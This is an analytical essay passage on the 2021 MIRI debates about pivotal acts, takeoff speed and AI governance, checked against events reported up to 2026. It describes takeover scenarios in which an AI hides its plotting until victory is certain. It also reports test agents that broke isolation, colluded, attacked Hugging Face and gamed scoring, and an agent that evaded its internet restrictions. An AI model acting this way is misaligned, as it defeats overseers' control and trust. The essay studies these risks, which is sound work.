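At the end of the 4 October log, which Ngo and Yudkowsky also published, Soares named two big cruxes. The first was whether "deep generality" is a good concept. He asked whether it quickly turns AI systems from "nonscary" to "scary", and whether the systems people build will acquire it before systems without it have ended the acute risk period. The second was how easily politics or nonscary AI systems alone could end that period. He suspected that progress on the second question had to wait until Ngo had thought about governance strategies.

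The two cruxes are connected because politics takes time. If AI systems become dangerous suddenly, governments may not have the warning or the years that a treaty needs. A gradual change may give them both, along with useful AI systems to help with inspection. Ngo could not settle the political question just by writing a better plan, because any plan's success depends partly on how AI develops.

### What governments had done by autumn 2026

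Governments have acted most on chips. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions in 2023. The United States persuaded them without threatening force, a better result than Yudkowsky expected from allies. But it asked them to give up sales to one country, whereas the ban he had in mind would have required them to give up much of their own AI industry. The controls also hold back only China and leave the leading American companies free to continue.

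Profit has weakened the controls, as Yudkowsky's comparison with gold would suggest. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which had been too powerful to export under the controls, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Shulman's estimate of between two and ten years has held up so far. Reuters reported the same month that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine. The prototype had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

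In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese statement called an "AI Dialogue", Axios reported. These steps are closer to Ngo's joint project than anything that existed in 2021, but still far from it. His proposal depended on each government being able to see that the other was not racing. With an incident channel, each government chooses what to report, usually after something has gone wrong.

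On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Some developers had already paused parts of their training. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Apart from the auditors, the accord resembles the unenforced statement of principles that Shulman described five years earlier.

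Ngo, who has since left OpenAI and works independently, no longer writes as if the main obstacle were how much effort governments will make. In a later comment he wrote that companies building AGI had "heavily captured" AI safety, and that how and why this happened was the most important lesson of the past decade. An accord that let those companies choose their own auditors would not reassure him much. MIRI now calls for an international halt, and Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that states must be ready to enforce one by destroying data centres that violate it.

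## Does safety depend on one decisive act by the first developer?

Yudkowsky judged Ngo's proposals by whether they could stop every other AGI project, and on 5 September 2021 Ngo briefly objected to that standard. Yudkowsky had suggested asking people what they knew, rather than what they were unsure about, that made alignment look achievable. Ngo thought this was fair but said that the "pivotal act" framing "builds in doom by default". Yudkowsky offered to debate this if Ngo considered it a crux, though he thought the log would be easier to publish if they kept to one subject. He said it was a big crux for him, since many people are optimistic only because they suppose that less dangerous uses of an AGI could save the world. Ngo said he was happy to work within the framing for now, and they moved on to whether a mind can have obedience as its goal.

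The two men therefore assumed the framing without defending it, and Ngo's objection is still reasonable. Anyone who asks which act will save the world has already accepted that the world will end without one, so they would count a measure that cuts the risk by a fifth as a failure.

The pivotal-act framing assumes that little time will pass between the first AGI and one that could end the world, that few actors will have AGI during that time, and that AI will go quickly from too weak to matter to strong enough to be fatal. If all this is true, one group may get one chance to act. If not, people may be able to reduce the danger in many steps, as health workers did when they eradicated smallpox over many years and in dozens of countries. AI is harder in one respect, because better chips and algorithms keep making a dangerous system easier to build, so partial measures would have to improve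 faster than the danger grows.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Christiano disputed the sudden jump. On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two then debated it live. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought GPT-3 was already essentially AGI technology and people only had to scale it up over the coming decades, with gradual and predictable effects. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and the discovery would probably take people by surprise.

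Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as world economic output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so the world would look very strange before any AI could take it over. He reasoned that if somebody can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that merely transformed the economy.

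In the live debate, he suggested estimating how long AI systems take to become twice as impactful. He expected this to take about a year, not a few weeks, when AI contributes about as much as people do. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, it might double it again in six months, and again in three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into one year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months). So even a gradual takeoff can end very quickly, but people get a warning and a period of useful AI first.

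This would weaken each of the framing's assumptions. People would have more time, and they could use powerful but non-fatal AI systems to find security flaws, inspect other projects and study alignment. Other developers could build something nearly as good as the leader's system, so the leader could not overpower them, and a decisive act might be impossible as well as unnecessary. However, having more developers would also increase the chance that one of them is careless.

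Christiano did not discuss pivotal acts in this debate, but in June 2022 he published a list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, in which he argued that the idea was misguided. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the risk in several ways, none of which would have to be decisive on its own: advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively.

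### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker AI would come first, but he did not expect its effects to be in proportion to its abilities. He pointed out that chimpanzees' brains have most of what human brains have, yet chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also compared an AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, but if they produce 1,001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations.

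Power in a real reactor rises less suddenly than this suggests. In uranium fuel, a little under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds or longer after the fission that causes them. When every 1,000 neutrons lead to 1,001 in the next generation, the reaction cannot grow without these late ones, so the power takes about a minute to double or triple. This gives the operators time to respond. Developers might have similar time if AI's improvement has to wait for something slow, such as experiments or people.

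Yudkowsky's example of concealment is harder to answer. In it, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators doesn't attack, because it would get caught, but one that can hide everything does. Even if its ability to hide improves smoothly, people see no small attacks before the large one.

He thought developers would have a similar reason to wait. If their AI could design nanotechnology that was not quite good enough to save the world, showing it to anyone would only attract unwelcome attention. He therefore thought sensible developers would not transform the world until they could also prevent its destruction. If that took them much longer than six months, he expected somebody else to build an AI that destroyed it. This is his best argument for a single act, because it explains why useful intermediate steps might never happen even if they were technically possible. But it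 applies only to developers who intend to override everybody else, and a company that sells its models has good reason to show what they can do.

### Whether people smooth the transition

Ngo expected people to fill the gaps in what AI could do, which would smooth its impact. Christiano's essay similarly argued that by the time AI replaced the last people in a process, those people would be adding only modestly to its output, so replacing them would not cause a sudden surge. Yudkowsky said this was not a good description of how cars replaced horses or how AI replaced people at Go.

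If AI does nine-tenths of the work on a research project almost instantly, but people take as long as before on the remaining tenth, the project can go at most ten times faster. If AI then takes over half of what remains, the limit rises to twenty times, and it keeps rising in steps as AI takes over more. If AI takes over everything that remains at once, the limit disappears. Ngo and Christiano's view depended on AI taking over the last human tasks one by one. Yudkowsky expected AI to take over many of them together, because he thought that one general ability underlies them.

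Yudkowsky also expected laws and institutions to keep AI's economic effects modest until an AI could act without permission. He said that an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because most of the delay comes from bureaucracy. He told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Driverless taxis have since begun carrying paying passengers in several American cities, so regulators have been somewhat more permissive than he expected.

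Christiano conceded that one kind of delay could produce a sudden takeoff. He thought such a takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

So far, human work has still limited the pace. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed still needed human intervention. Ngo's argument predicts this gap between writing code and releasing a product, but progress could still jump if AI learns to do the remaining work.

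### The slide, the edge and the fall

Tallinn tried to identify the disagreement in a document of 18 September. He described Yudkowsky's view as a "pit of generality", in which an AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to improve itself catastrophically. He thought the other side accepted that the pit might exist, but expected a slow and messy descent with many opportunities to steer. He and Yudkowsky agreed on three terms: a "slide" during which AI becomes stranger and more capable, an "edge", and a "fall". Yudkowsky thought the slide could take months or perhaps a couple of years, but did not expect the fall to take years. He also allowed that "weird half-able AGIs" might affect the world for an extended period.

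This is a large concession, because a long slide is when gradual measures would have to work. Yudkowsky replied that he could not recall a history book passage in which slow, messy events gave well-intentioned people many chances to steer and everything turned out well. Tallinn agreed that this put the burden of proof on the optimists. He considered an accident at an AI laboratory the most likely route to catastrophe, though with much less confidence than Yudkowsky. He also took the long time humans needed to build AI as a sign that the slide was not too steep. He did not understand why Christiano found it reassuring that people, unlike evolution, are aiming for general intelligence, since driving fast towards a cliff does not cushion the fall.

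Yudkowsky then described how the slide might mislead people. A young AI might plot openly before it realised it should hide its plotting. Its operators would train this behaviour away, or the AI would learn to conceal it, and either way the operators would see the problem disappear and carry on. The AI would then wait until it was almost certain to win. He admitted that events might start earlier and more chaotically, and said he was trying to correct for his own bias on that point.

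In his notes on the same debate, Soares identified two claims that Yudkowsky seemed confident about but had not fully explained. The first was that AI able to end the acute risk period differs in kind from earlier systems, which hardly matter. The second was that such AI would arrive "the day after tomorrow", in a world politically much like that of 2021. Soares imagined Ngo answering that by then everybody might be ten times richer and the major governments might have their own AGI projects. He imagined Yudkowsky replying that people who say the future will be surprising always seem to picture pleasant surprises.

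Shah accepted in November that a pivotal act might be necessary but was more hopeful about reaching the point where someone could perform one. He expected AI's heuristics to become gradually less shallow, with no sharp change in kind, and some coordination to avoid the riskiest things.

In the question session that followed the series in March 2022, a reader asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a detailed story in which things go well, including what people use early AGI for or how they prevent catastrophic uses. Shah offered an old document, which he said mostly covered the time before any AI could kill everyone. Another participant warned that people who describe hopeful futures one property at a time may combine properties that cannot occur together. For example, gradual progress may be incompatible with having only a few careful leaders, because it makes it easier for others to catch up.

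In that session, Christiano also said that alignment methods that fail on stronger AI typically work until the AI can overpower or outsmart the people overseeing it. So he expected AI's abilities to improve steadily, but not necessarily people's control over it.

### Which takeoff does 2026 resemble?

When Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a world on the way to takeoff would look like, Christiano guessed that people would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI and hardware research, up from perhaps $110 billion. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Much of this pays for data centres rather than research, but the spending is closer to what Christiano described.

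General measures of ability have also risen steadily. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI gives for the period since 2024. Anthropic said that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" grew from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. AI's larger role in research has not yet visibly sped up progress on the index, though research done in August will affect later models.

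Individual abilities can still jump even when the average improves smoothly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the standard conditions. Yudkowsky's argument requires only one such jump, in an ability that matters for taking over the world.

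The clearest evidence against a leap from harmless to fatal came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The agents were able to attack a company but were nowhere near strong enough to end the world, and people discovered the attack and could respond. The agents also did not hide as well as the AI in Yudkowsky's story, though he had allowed for chaotic early events like this.

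### More than one first developer

In Yudkowsky's favourable case, only a very few actors have AGI. Several companies are now close to the frontier. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on an index of general ability run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Before the end of the month, another Anthropic model had scored 58 and Google had announced a new model. These leads last weeks, which would leave little time for a decisive act even if one of these systems were strong enough to attempt it.

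Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are further behind. Xiaomi said in September that its best one scored 46 on the same index, slightly ahead of rivals from two other Chinese developers. Companies can keep their newest models to themselves for a while, but nobody can recall a model after releasing its weights. If an open-weight model became dangerous, an agreement among the leading companies would not be enough.

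Planning decisive acts is also more dangerous when there are many leading developers. In a note to the Tallinn discussion, Bensinger advised readers to learn about the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each take a drastic step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their pivotal act is safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 41%. A developer who believes that the first to build AGI must save the world also has a reason to hurry.

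### Can the leaders choose to stop?

The case for a single act includes a pause, because the first developers have to refrain from scaling their AI while they prepare. Leading companies paused parts of their work in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI stopped some of the training for its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August. Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. After an agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

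So developers can stop, even when they lose a lot by it. But these pauses were partial, and each company decided on its own. Anthropic and Google introduced new models while OpenAI was holding back, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it resumed its largest run. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

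A company's willingness to stop also depends on its lead. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the close race that Christiano's view implies, Anthropic would therefore continue development.
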